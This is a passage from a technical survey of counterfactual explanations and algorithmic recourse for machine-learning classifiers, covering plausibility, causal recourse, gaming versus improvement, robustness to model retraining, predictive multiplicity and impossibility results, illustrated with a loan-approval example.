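| Measure | Augustin and colleagues | Direct pixel search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change to the image (L1) | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
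| Average score for the desired class | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is more realistic) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Users found the change meaningful | 62% | 48% | 39% |
| Users found the image realistic | 35% | 25% | 52% |

The more realistic images needed two and a half times as much change as those from the direct search. The 20 users found Blended Diffusion's images realistic most often but its changes least meaningful, so an image can look real without showing the target class. None of these figures come from the two-classifier version, which an ordinary classifier needs.

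*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) does not use the second classifier. Its method first identifies the region of the image that matters most for the decision, then removes part of the classifier's gradient and uses a diffusion model to make the change realistic. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on photographs and faces. Such rankings need some caution, since *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found that evaluation procedures in this field differ widely and often consist of inspecting individual examples.

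### Solutions that no real case supports

A classifier can approve a small region of inputs that contains no real cases. Suppose a forest of decision trees approves everyone with an income above £60,000 and, because its splits happen to overlap, also anyone with an income between £41,000 and £42,000 and a debt between £17,000 and £18,000. If no customer has ever been in that second region, nothing in the data supports the approval, but the region could still contain the nearest approved input for an applicant who earns £40,000.

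Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a solution unjustified. A solution is justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, and the model gives every point on the path the same class. To test for this, they draw many random points around a starting case, up to the distance of the nearest correctly classified case of the other class. They link neighbouring points that the model places in that other class and check whether each linked group reaches a training case, searching further out if necessary.

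They then took the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby solutions were unjustified and ran existing search methods on them, including growing spheres and LORE, which looks for few changed features:

| Data and classifier | Cases with unjustified solutions nearby | Growing spheres: solutions that were justified | LORE: solutions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% | 70% |
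| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 93% | 100% |
| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94% | 98% |

Unjustified pockets were therefore common, but the searches usually ended outside them. On the reoffending data, only 6 per cent of the solutions that growing spheres found for these vulnerable cases were in a pocket. LORE did better, probably because it doesn't require the shortest L2 distance, so its solutions can be further from the starting case, beyond the pockets.

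Justification is a weaker requirement than plausibility. In the loan model, the whole approved side is one connected region, so as long as the model correctly approves at least one real applicant, every solution is justified, even the maximum-score input at (3, −3, 3), which resembles no real applicant. Laugel and colleagues also report early experiments in which adversarial examples met their definition of justification. The test can find regions that contain no correctly classified real example, but it doesn't filter out extreme inputs or adversarial examples.

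### Plausible or faithful?

When an autoencoder or a diffusion model makes a solution realistic, the realism comes from that model and not from the classifier. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Three methods each changed the same 9 until the network classified it as a 7 with high confidence. One result looked almost exactly like the original 9, one looked like an adversarial example, and the one from REVISE looked much more like a real 7. All three are valid, so we can't use validity to tell which best represents what the network has learned about 7s.

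Altmeyer and colleagues call a solution faithful if it resembles the inputs that the classifier itself associates with the class. To generate such inputs, they start from a random input and repeatedly take a step that raises the class's logit, adding some noise each time. They then compute two average distances:

- Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the solution to these generated inputs.
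- Implausibility is the average distance from the solution to real cases of the desired class.

ECCCo needs no second model. It minimises the usual classification loss and distance, plus two penalties. The first is the negative of the desired class's logit, which pulls the solution towards inputs that the classifier strongly associates with that class. The second uses conformal prediction to list every class that the classifier can't reasonably rule out for an input, and grows when the list contains more than one.

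These are the results on data about Californian house prices. The second group of networks had also learned to generate realistic data, which is known as joint energy training:

| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy training | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
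| Joint energy training | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy training | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's solutions are about equally plausible for ordinary networks and for those with joint energy training, so a user who saw only those solutions couldn't tell that the ordinary networks model the data much less well. ECCCo's solutions reveal the difference because they are implausible for the ordinary networks and nearly as plausible as REVISE's for the others. With joint energy training, REVISE's solutions are also as faithful as ECCCo's, so the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness largely disappears when the classifier has learned what real cases look like.

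The faithfulness figures favour ECCCo because it raises the same logit that is used to generate the inputs it is measured against. The gains are modest for ordinary networks, at 9 per cent here, and on the handwritten digits the scores of a simple network ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248. The generated inputs depend on where the program stops, as maximum-score inputs do, and Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo sometimes overshoots. Measuring unfaithfulness this way also requires a gradient, which rules out tree ensembles.

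Poyiadzi and colleagues would reply that an applicant wants to get a loan, not to study a network. In their view, a counterfactual is meant to be acted on. They add that classifiers are less reliable where data are sparse, so someone who follows an implausible suggestion may get the loan and then default. Parmentier and Vidal also put plausible and achievable advice first. They reject trading it off against distance, because a misleading target is useless however near it is.

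This reply is convincing when the goal is to advise an applicant. If the classifier approves the input REVISE suggests, the suggestion is true of the classifier, and the applicant needs nothing more from it. But a developer who wants to know why the classifier approves that input, or what else it would approve, needs the solutions that REVISE's autoencoder excludes from the search.

### What the constraints hide

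Excluding an input from the search doesn't change the classifier's decision about it. Wachter and colleagues exposed the law-school network's reliance on race only because their search could change the race of the two black students. If the search had held race fixed to give the students achievable advice, it would have suggested changes to their exam scores and would not have revealed the network's reliance on race.

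Running the search with and without a constraint shows how much the constraint hides. In Parmentier and Vidal's credit card results, the average distance from the customer to the solution was 0.56 with the isolation forest and 0.03 without it. The classifier therefore gives the desired class to unusual inputs very close to these customers, and a customer willing to misreport a few details might exploit that. A developer can lift the constraints one at a time and look at the solutions that appear.

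A lender that uses the isolation forest only to filter its explanations will keep approving the strange inputs that the filter removes. To catch them, it has to run the same test on incoming applications. At Parmentier and Vidal's setting, the test would also flag about one in ten ordinary customers like those it was trained on, so someone would have to review those applications by hand.

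## If someone makes the suggested change, will the outcome follow?

In the loan model, the rejected applicant reaches a score of 0.5 by raising their income by 1.5 standard deviations, provided that their debt, their years in the job and the model itself stay the same. Earning that much more may take a year or longer, and any of those three can change in the meantime. Even if the lender then approves the loan, the applicant may be no more likely to repay it.

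### Features move together

Suppose the applicant uses part of any extra income to pay off debt, so that each extra unit of income lowers debt by 0.5. One more unit of income then raises the logit by 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the applicant needs only 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 more units of income.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build such effects into the search. They describe the world with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each feature. The equation computes the feature from its causes and adds a term u for everything the data don't record. An action is an intervention, which replaces one feature's equation with a chosen value, and the remaining equations then give the effects on other features. If debt = −0.5 · income + u, the calculation for the applicant is:

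1. Work out u from the present values. Income is −0.5 and debt is 1, so u = 0.75.
2. Set income to 0.7, which is 1.2 more than before.
3. Recompute debt with the same u. It falls to −0.35 + 0.75 = 0.4, and the logit is 1.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.

The search minimises only the effort of the actions, because the fall in debt takes no further effort. In Karimi and colleagues' example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. For someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, the nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But if this person saves 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance and reaches the same total. Relative to each feature's range, the raise is about half as large a change as the $5,000 increase in the balance.

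They also compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model trained on German credit data classed as risky. Advice that ignored the causal links took on average 39 per cent more effort to follow for a logistic regression and 65 per cent more for a decision tree. They estimated the causal equations by linear regression, so these figures depend on how accurate those equations are.

In other cases, advice that ignores causes fails outright. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant who raises their income by moving to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment. If our applicant's new job adds 1.5 to income but takes 0.5 off years in the job, the logit reaches only −1 and the score 0.27. To be approved after changing jobs, they would need 2 more units of income. If the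 lender mentions only income, the applicant is given no reason to stay in their current job.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual is sure to work, in general, only if the changed features affect no other features. The applicant could try to hold everything else constant, but the distance doesn't count the effort that takes. The paper's framework also handles features that people can influence but not set directly, such as a credit score, which may rise when someone pays off a debt. A search that holds the credit score constant would miss this.

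### When nobody knows the causal equations

A lender's data may show that people with higher incomes have less debt, but that doesn't mean a raise would reduce anyone's debt. Family wealth might separately raise income and lower debt. In that case, an applicant who adds only 1.2 to income stops at a score of 0.35, because their debt doesn't fall. The simpler advice to add 1.5 works whether or not a raise reduces debt, so a lender who is unsure can recommend that.

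A causal graph records which features affect which others, but not how strongly. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that even a correct graph isn't enough to guarantee that a suggested change will produce the outcome. They construct two sets of equations that give the same predictions for every possible observation and experiment, but different predictions for the same individual. More data can't show which set is right, so a change that affects other features is guaranteed to work only if the true equations are known.

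Without those equations, one can still look for advice that will probably work. Their first method averages over many equations that fit the data. The second estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action leaves alone. Both ask for a safety margin:

average predicted score ≥ 0.5 + γ · standard deviation of the predicted score

A larger γ makes the advice safer and more demanding. They tested the methods on simulated loan applicants, for whom they knew the true equations. These are the results for a logistic regression with γ = 2.5, where cost is the size of the change as a percentage of each feature's range:

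| Causal equations used | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 100% | 15.8 |
| One fitted set, linear | 19% | 15.4 |
| One fitted set, flexible curves | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many fitted sets | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people (neural network) | 94% | 23.7 |

The single fitted sets of equations did badly because the changes they recommend only just reach the threshold, where a small error in the equations is enough to cause a refusal. With a random forest, the same two methods succeeded 94 and 92 per cent of the time, so the failure rate also depends on the classifier.

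All these methods require a known causal graph. If the graph is unknown, someone has to build it from expert knowledge or experiments. If only part of the graph is known, the lender should recommend only actions whose effects it can estimate from that part.

### Gaming and improvement

Suppose the applicant borrows from a relative to pay off a bank loan. The recorded debt falls and the score rises, but the applicant owes as much as before. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming as a response that changes the prediction without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. Improvement changes the outcome as well. For a whole population, they measure it as

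improvement = average outcome after people respond to the classifier − average outcome before

The same action can be improvement or gaming, depending on what causes what. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that scores job applicants partly on contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more are improving if contributing makes people better engineers, but they are gaming the score if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing classifiers that encourage improvement could also be used to work out the causal graph, so the design problem is at least as hard as causal discovery.

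Features that don't cause the outcome can still be highly predictive, so dropping all of them would be a crude remedy. Miller and colleagues show that a classifier based only on an effect of skill can still encourage people to become more skilled, provided that they find this easier than faking the effect.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, leave the classifier alone and change the advice. They look for the cheapest action after which the good outcome itself is likely:

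minimise cost(action) subject to P(good outcome | action, applicant) ≥ γ

The answer includes only causes of the outcome, since changing anything else takes effort and gains nothing. It also brings a minimum chance of approval, as long as the average score of people who take the action equals their true rate of good outcomes. Call the approved share a. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people at most the threshold t, so the average score γ can't exceed a + (1 − a)t. Rearranged, this gives

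a ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of t = 0.5, at least 90 per cent are approved. If a lender's threshold is 0.8, the same advice guarantees approval for only 75 per cent.

König and colleagues compared the improvement-focused method with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse, which accounts for links between features but is still designed only to improve the score. In a simulation of hiring programmers, both alternatives recommended only polishing one's GitHub profile, for example by adding commits (recorded code changes). Almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort.

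In a simulation where every feature affected the outcome, so that gaming was impossible, causal recourse led to a good outcome only about half the time. This is expected when the target score is 0.5, because an applicant who just reaches it has about an even chance of defaulting if the score is accurate.

Advice on how to improve is less useful to someone who wants to contest the decision, because it can't reveal that a model relies on a spurious link, for example with the applicant's country of origin. The law-school search with race held fixed has the same limitation.

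### Costs that the data don't record

All these searches need a measure of how hard each action is, and lenders rarely know how hard a change would be for a particular person. Barocas and colleagues question the usual substitute, which is to scale each feature by how much it varies in the training data. A year in the job might then be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice.

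Whether the advice helps also depends on how long the change takes. If getting a $5,000 raise takes six months of gruelling work, and six more months in the job would be enough for approval anyway, the advice to earn more is pointless. It is the right advice for someone who needs credit immediately and has an offer of a better-paid job. People also have goals that the model doesn't cover. A person who wants a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in the old one just to get a loan.

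Barocas and colleagues identify two more assumptions that such advice makes about the model. Advice to "increase" a feature assumes that more is always better, but a model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who stays too long could do worse. Most advice also treats the decision as yes or no, but lenders also set interest rates. An applicant may raise their income enough to qualify for an expensive loan without learning what a cheaper one would have required. The lender chooses which loan the advice is for, and could choose the most profitable one.

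The obvious remedy is to ask applicants about their circumstances, but many would rather not tell a lender about their health, family and plans. Offering a list of alternatives is less intrusive, though lenders may refuse because it reveals more of the model.

### The lender retrains the model

Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data. Suppose that while our applicant is working towards a higher income, the loan model becomes

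logit = 1.5·income − debt + 2·years − 1.2

Here are three changes the applicant could have made under the old model:

| Change | Score under the old model | Score under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Years in the job up by 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Income up by 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Under the old model, the first two suggestions required equally small changes. Under the new model, the applicant who stayed in the job gets the loan, but the one who earned more is refused because income has less weight. Aiming for a score of 0.9 would have protected the applicant who earned more, but it requires a 73 per cent larger increase in income.

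Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to study systematically whether suggested changes still work after a model is retrained. They trained a model, found changes that would make it accept the people it had rejected, and trained the same kind of model on newer or different data. They then checked whether the second model would accept those people with the changes made. The data came from criminal justice, education and credit. In each case, the two datasets came from different times or places, or one was a corrected version of the other. All three kinds of shift could invalidate the suggested changes, including those found by causal methods.

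They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that cheaper advice is more likely to fail. Cheaper solutions tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller shift leaves them on the wrong side. For a linear model whose boundary moves by a distance s without tilting, they derive

share of advice that fails = 1 − e^(−ρs)

where 1/ρ is the average distance of the solutions past the old boundary. If that average is 0.5 and the boundary moves by 0.25, 39 per cent of the advice fails. The formula assumes that a search is equally likely to stop at every step, which real searches aren't. The loan example also shows that cost isn't everything, since a change in one weight affected two equally cheap solutions very differently.

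Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals fail under a wider range of model changes. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. These included new training data, a few wrong labels, a different architecture and slightly altered weights. The counterfactuals came from Wachter and colleagues' gradient search. On average, 68 per cent still worked on the altered networks for breast cancer data, 60 per cent for wine quality and 59 per cent for diabetes. The figure was 52 per cent for HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit, so nearly half the applicants who did exactly as advised would have been refused.

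### Equally accurate models that disagree

Advice can fail even if the data haven't changed, because many different models may fit the same data about equally well, and which one a lender gets can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of a model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model's but which classifies at least one case differently.

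*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures. Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one competing model classifies differently from the best model. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single competing model classifies differently. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants and three competing models, each of which reverses the best model's decision for a different group of five. The discrepancy is 5 per cent, but the ambiguity is 15 per cent, because 15 people's decisions depend on which model the lender picks. The paper applies the measures to predictions of rearrest, where the baseline models were wrong about a third of the time or more.

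*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that competing models may also agree on every decision but differ in their scores. If one model gives an applicant 0.55 and another gives 0.95, both approve the applicant at a threshold of 0.5, but only the second does at 0.8.

Similar networks are especially likely to disagree about counterfactuals. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, networks that differed from the original only in their random starting weights classified 4.6 per cent of ordinary test cases differently, averaged over the four datasets. But on the breast cancer data, they did not assign the intended class to half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method. Most ordinary cases lie well away from the decision boundary, where the networks agree, while a search for the nearest counterfactual stops right beside it.

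Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that counterfactuals resembling real data were more likely than ordinary ones to remain valid on models refitted to the same data. In König and colleagues' simulations, refitting hardly affected improvement-focused advice but often invalidated both alternatives. Different models can rely on different effects of skill, such as GitHub commits, but any accurate model has to give higher scores to people who have become more skilled.

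### Methods that allow for model changes

A robust method builds possible changes to the model into the search. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which prepares for the worst change within a limit:

minimise over x' the largest value, over all allowed model changes, of [loss(x') + λ · d(x, x')]

The loss measures how far the changed model is from approving x', and λ sets the weight of the distance. In the loan model, suppose each weight and the constant may change by up to 0.2. If an applicant raises only their income, to a value i above zero, the worst case lowers the logit by 0.2 · (i + 1 + 1), where the two ones stand for debt and the constant. The lowest possible logit is therefore 1.8i − 2.4. This reaches 0 at i = 1.33, so the applicant has to raise their income by 1.83 instead of 1.5.

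That still isn't enough for the retrained model above, which lowered the weight of income by 0.5 and would give the applicant a score of 0.45. With a limit of 0.5, they would have to add 2.5, and the new score would be 0.69. The guarantee is correct in both cases, but it is useful only if the limit is realistic, and wider limits require a larger change from the applicant.

Later methods represent the possible changes differently:

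- RNCE certifies that a network will accept the solution after any change to its weights within a small range.
- APΔS tries random weight changes and accepts a solution only if it survives all 1,378 of them. If fewer than 99.5 per cent of such changes were harmless, the chance of this would be below 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or 0.1 per cent.
- BetaRCE retrains the model 32 times on resampled data and requires 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of such models would accept the solution.
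- RobX adds random noise to the solution, checks that the score stays high and steady, and otherwise moves the solution towards a real case that passes this test.

Kostrzewa and Zięba compared these methods on the same altered networks. "Still accepted" is the share of all requests that received a solution which worked on the original network and, on average, on the altered ones. Distance is the average change per feature, divided by the median absolute deviation:

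| Method | Credit: still accepted | Credit: distance | Breast cancer: still accepted | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.0% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest real case | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| ROAR | 86.2% | 0.48 | 94.6% | 1.23 |
| APΔS | 93.8% | 0.36 | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE | 97.7% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
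| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

On the credit data, the methods that almost never failed required at least twice as much change as Wachter and colleagues' method. That method's gradient search evidently missed the nearest solutions, since APΔS found closer ones, so the ratio to the smallest possible change is probably higher. Distance alone doesn't prevent failure. The nearest real case is almost as far away as RNCE's solution, but it fails far more often on the credit data.

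APΔS seems to offer a good trade-off on the credit data but performs badly on the breast cancer data, where its solutions survived only 11 per cent of changes in starting weights. Its certificate covers weight changes about as large as those from a brief update on new data, which were at most 0.008 on the breast cancer data. When Kostrzewa and Zięba trained networks from different starting weights on resampled data, individual weights differed by 0.6 or more, although such networks can make similar predictions. With a range that wide, APΔS found no solution in any of the cases they tried. RNCE's solutions survived retraining, but its certificate also covers only small changes and did not guarantee that they would.

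Estimates of how large a change ROAR recommends vary widely. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) reports changes up to 10 times as large as those from its own method, PROBE, and *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports changes up to 30 times as large as its own. For one neural network in the 2024 paper, ROAR's average recommended change was larger than the difference between the two most dissimilar people in the data. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's results for the credit data, ROAR's solutions were only 10 per cent further from the starting point than those of Wachter and colleagues' method, but 7 per cent of them didn't work even on the original network. ROAR was designed for linear models and needs a local linear approximation of any other model, so its results depend heavily on the approximation and the settings.

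Two methods give the user more direct control. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generator of solutions once, then lets the user set the minimum average score across a group of models. A bank could set the minimum at 0.6 for one customer and 0.8 for another without retraining. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require both a high score and a low variance between plausible models, and derive a probabilistic guarantee from these two requirements.

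A margin also helps applicants who don't hit the target exactly. PROBE lets the user choose how often such misses may lead to refusal. If each feature of our applicant ends up off target by a random error with standard deviation 0.1, the logit varies with standard deviation 0.3, because the weight vector has length 3. An applicant who aims exactly for the threshold is then refused half the time. To be refused only 5 per cent of the time, they must aim for a logit of 0.49, which means adding 1.75 to income instead of 1.5.

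### When many people follow the same advice

If enough people act on the advice, they change the data from which the lender trains its next model. Robust methods usually leave out this effect and treat the new model as independent of what applicants do. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, return to the example of programmers who add GitHub commits. Once many unqualified applicants automate their commits, commits no longer indicate skill. A retrained model then no longer counts them in an applicant's favour, so people who followed the advice are refused again.

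Even advice that targets real causes can stop working once people follow it. In one example, 55 per cent of applicants with a degree and an active GitHub profile are qualified, and the employer accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is above 50 per cent. The rejected applicants have no degree and are less self-motivated on average, a trait the employer can't observe. Getting a degree improves their chances, but only 18 per cent become qualified. If they supply a fifth of the data for the next model, the rate among all applicants with a degree and an active profile falls to 43 per cent, and the employer rejects the whole group, including those it would have accepted before.

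König and colleagues prove that this can't happen when neither the decision nor the advice depends on effects of the outcome. They also simulated several kinds of causal relationship and college admissions based on predicted grades. A third of the new training data came from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions simulation, acceptance rates for these people dropped by nearly 80 per cent with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse. With improvement-focused advice, the rates didn't change in any of the simulations. Each simulation had one cause and one effect, and they deliberately made the effect easier to change, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to real lenders. The direction is more reliable, because it follows from the theory.

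### Should the lender honour its advice?

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. The lender would have to grant the loan to an applicant who made the recommended changes, even if the model had changed in the meantime. Rawal and colleagues add that a lender who breaks such a promise harms the applicant and loses credibility.

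Such a promise can lose the lender money. The lender in the first section earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it uses a threshold of 0.8. Under the old model, our applicant would reach 0.8 by adding 2.19 to income. Under the new one, they would score 0.58 after the same change, and if that is their true chance of repaying, the lender loses about 1.1 units on average by keeping the promise. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup object more strongly when following the advice would raise the applicant's score but not their chance of repaying. The lender then knows this from the start, and a guarantee amounts to "a binding commitment to misclassification".

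*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) suggests that the conflict is smaller when lenders choose their advice carefully. In its economic model, a decision maker offers advice only when it would benefit from accepting the people who complete it, so it has no reason to reject them afterwards. Refusing people who don't complete the advice is harder to commit to, because some of them would have been profitable anyway. The result doesn't cover a lender that changes its view of the risk between giving the advice and making the final decision.

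It seems fairest for the lender to promise approval to applicants who make the suggested change by a set date. The lender decides when to retrain and can spread the losses over many loans, while an applicant who has spent a year on useless advice can't recover the year. To limit its losses, the lender should recommend only actions that it expects to improve repayment, and check them against several retrained models first. It could avoid most of the remaining risk by demanding a larger change from everyone, but then every applicant would have to do more because of a model update that might never affect them.

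## What do one solution and many solutions reveal about the model?

Applicants use a solution as advice. Auditors and developers use it as evidence about the model, but a single solution is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What one solution proves

Suppose a lender tells the loan applicant to raise their income by 1.5 standard deviations. Running the model on the changed input, (1, 1, 0), gives a score of 0.5. This proves what the model's score is at that input, and that the change is enough for someone who starts where the applicant did. It's tempting to conclude more, but in the loan model each of these conclusions would be wrong:

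- The unchanged features don't matter. In fact the model also uses debt and years in the job.
- There is no other way to get the loan. Adding 1.5 to years in the job works just as well.
- The same change works for other people. Someone with the same income and years but a debt of 2 would score only 0.27 after the raise.
- When a solution changes several features, all of them had to change. The nearest L2 solution changes all three features, but raising income alone is enough.

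A nearest solution does support a weaker version of the last conclusion. Each of its changes is necessary as long as the others stay as they are. If undoing one change still left the result at or above the threshold, that result would be a solution closer to the starting case, which contradicts the original being the nearest. In the L2 solution, for example, undoing the change in debt lowers the logit to −0.33, which means refusal. Solutions found by heuristic search aren't guaranteed to have this property.

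### Evidence of discrimination

Wachter and colleagues apply similar reasoning to race. If the nearest solution changes a person's recorded race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. If it didn't, restoring the original race would give a nearer solution with the same output. But a solution that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether the model relies on race. In the law-school results with weighted L1 distance, for example, an auditor who saw only the white students' counterfactuals would have missed the network's reliance on race.

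Checking explanations for more people doesn't always reveal a bias. Suppose the loan model also has a yes-or-no feature that lowers the logit by 0.5 for members of a minority. A member whose application otherwise matches our applicant's has to raise their income by 1.75 instead of 1.5. Under L1, changing the group adds only 0.5 to the logit per unit of distance, while raising income adds 2, so no member's nearest solution changes the group. The model therefore penalises every member without this showing up in any of the explanations. A better test is to switch the recorded group for many applicants, leave everything else the same and compare the scores. Even this test won't detect a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for the group.

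Wachter and colleagues add that dependence on race doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, because a lender may have a legal justification. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions are.

### Why the lender refused, and what would reverse the decision

A sufficient reason is one way to answer the question "Why was I refused?", which a counterfactual doesn't answer directly. It is a set of the applicant's own feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. No value can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. The counterpart of a sufficient reason is a contrastive explanation, which *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines as a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they are free to take other values.

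Suppose a lender approves anyone who has no missed payments and has either a high income or a guarantor. An applicant has missed payments, a low income and no guarantor.

| Sufficient reasons for the refusal | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | Missed payments and income |
| Low income and no guarantor | Missed payments and guarantor |

Each reason on the left shares at least one feature with every set on the right. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the general result that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. A feature therefore appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022).

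The applicant needs all the contrastive explanations to work out the reasons this way. If they knew only the first one, they would wrongly conclude that a low income alone guarantees refusal. The lender does approve people with low incomes who have a guarantor and no missed payments.

The nearest solution can also change a feature that isn't in any sufficient reason. In the three-tree example, the nearest L1 solution changes both income and debt. A large raise is enough by itself, and changing debt alone never works, so the only contrastive explanation is income and the only sufficient reason is the applicant's income of 35. The nearest solution includes debt only because changing both features takes less total change than a large raise alone.

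Sufficient reasons are sometimes too long to be useful. If each feature in the loan model can range from −3 to 3, our applicant could reverse the refusal by raising income by 1.5, raising years by 1.5 or lowering debt by 3. Because any one of these changes is enough, every sufficient reason must include all three features, which make up the whole application. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* also shows that finding a sufficient reason takes more calls to a solver than finding a contrastive explanation.

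### Properties that can't hold together

People would like an explanation method that always gives an answer and whose answers hold for everyone. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* proves that some such combinations are impossible. It covers classifiers whose features each have finitely many values, and defines nine properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
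| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases in the same class get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation lists only values that the case already has |
| Coreness | It lists only values shared by every case in the class |
| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly the listed values always changes the class, whatever the new values are |
| Novelty | It lists only values that the case doesn't have |
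| Strong validity | Every input with the listed values is in a different class from the case |
| Weak validity | Putting the listed values into the case changes its class |

No method can combine success with any of the following:

- coreness and non-triviality
- feasibility and sceptical validity
- feasibility and weak validity
- novelty and strong validity
- feasibility, novelty and non-triviality
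- equivalence, feasibility and non-triviality
- equivalence, novelty and non-triviality

Some of these conflicts are obvious, such as that an explanation can't list only present values and only new ones unless it is empty. The conflict between success, novelty and strong validity is less obvious, but a small example proves it. Suppose a classifier approves a form if exactly one of two boxes is ticked, and a person has ticked neither. Ticking the first box gets the form approved, but not every form with the first box ticked is approved, because the second might be ticked too. The same goes for the second box, and ticking both gets the form refused. So no set of new values guarantees approval for every form that contains it.

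All seven conflicts involve success, so a method can avoid them by sometimes giving no answer. Most existing methods give up strong validity instead. The paper calls their results credulous, meaning that the change works for the case being explained but may fail for another. In its example, a classifier chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would choose the mountains, but on a mild day it chooses the cinema even for a skier. Hot weather is a stronger explanation, because the classifier never chooses the cinema on a hot day.

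Checking a credulous explanation takes only one run of the model. Strong validity must hold for every input with the listed values. Checking it is co-NP-complete for classifiers written as logical formulas, which means that in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a set of logical constraints has no solution.

### Describing a whole region

A user who wants to know where a model gives high scores in general can search for regions instead of single inputs. Duong's *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)* documents software for bump hunting, which Friedman and Fisher introduced in 1999 to find regions where an outcome is high on average. The algorithm starts with a box around all the data and repeatedly peels a strip off one side, choosing the strip whose removal most raises the average outcome inside the box. This produces a sequence of nested boxes. To study a classifier, a user can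 run the algorithm on the classifier's scores instead of real outcomes.

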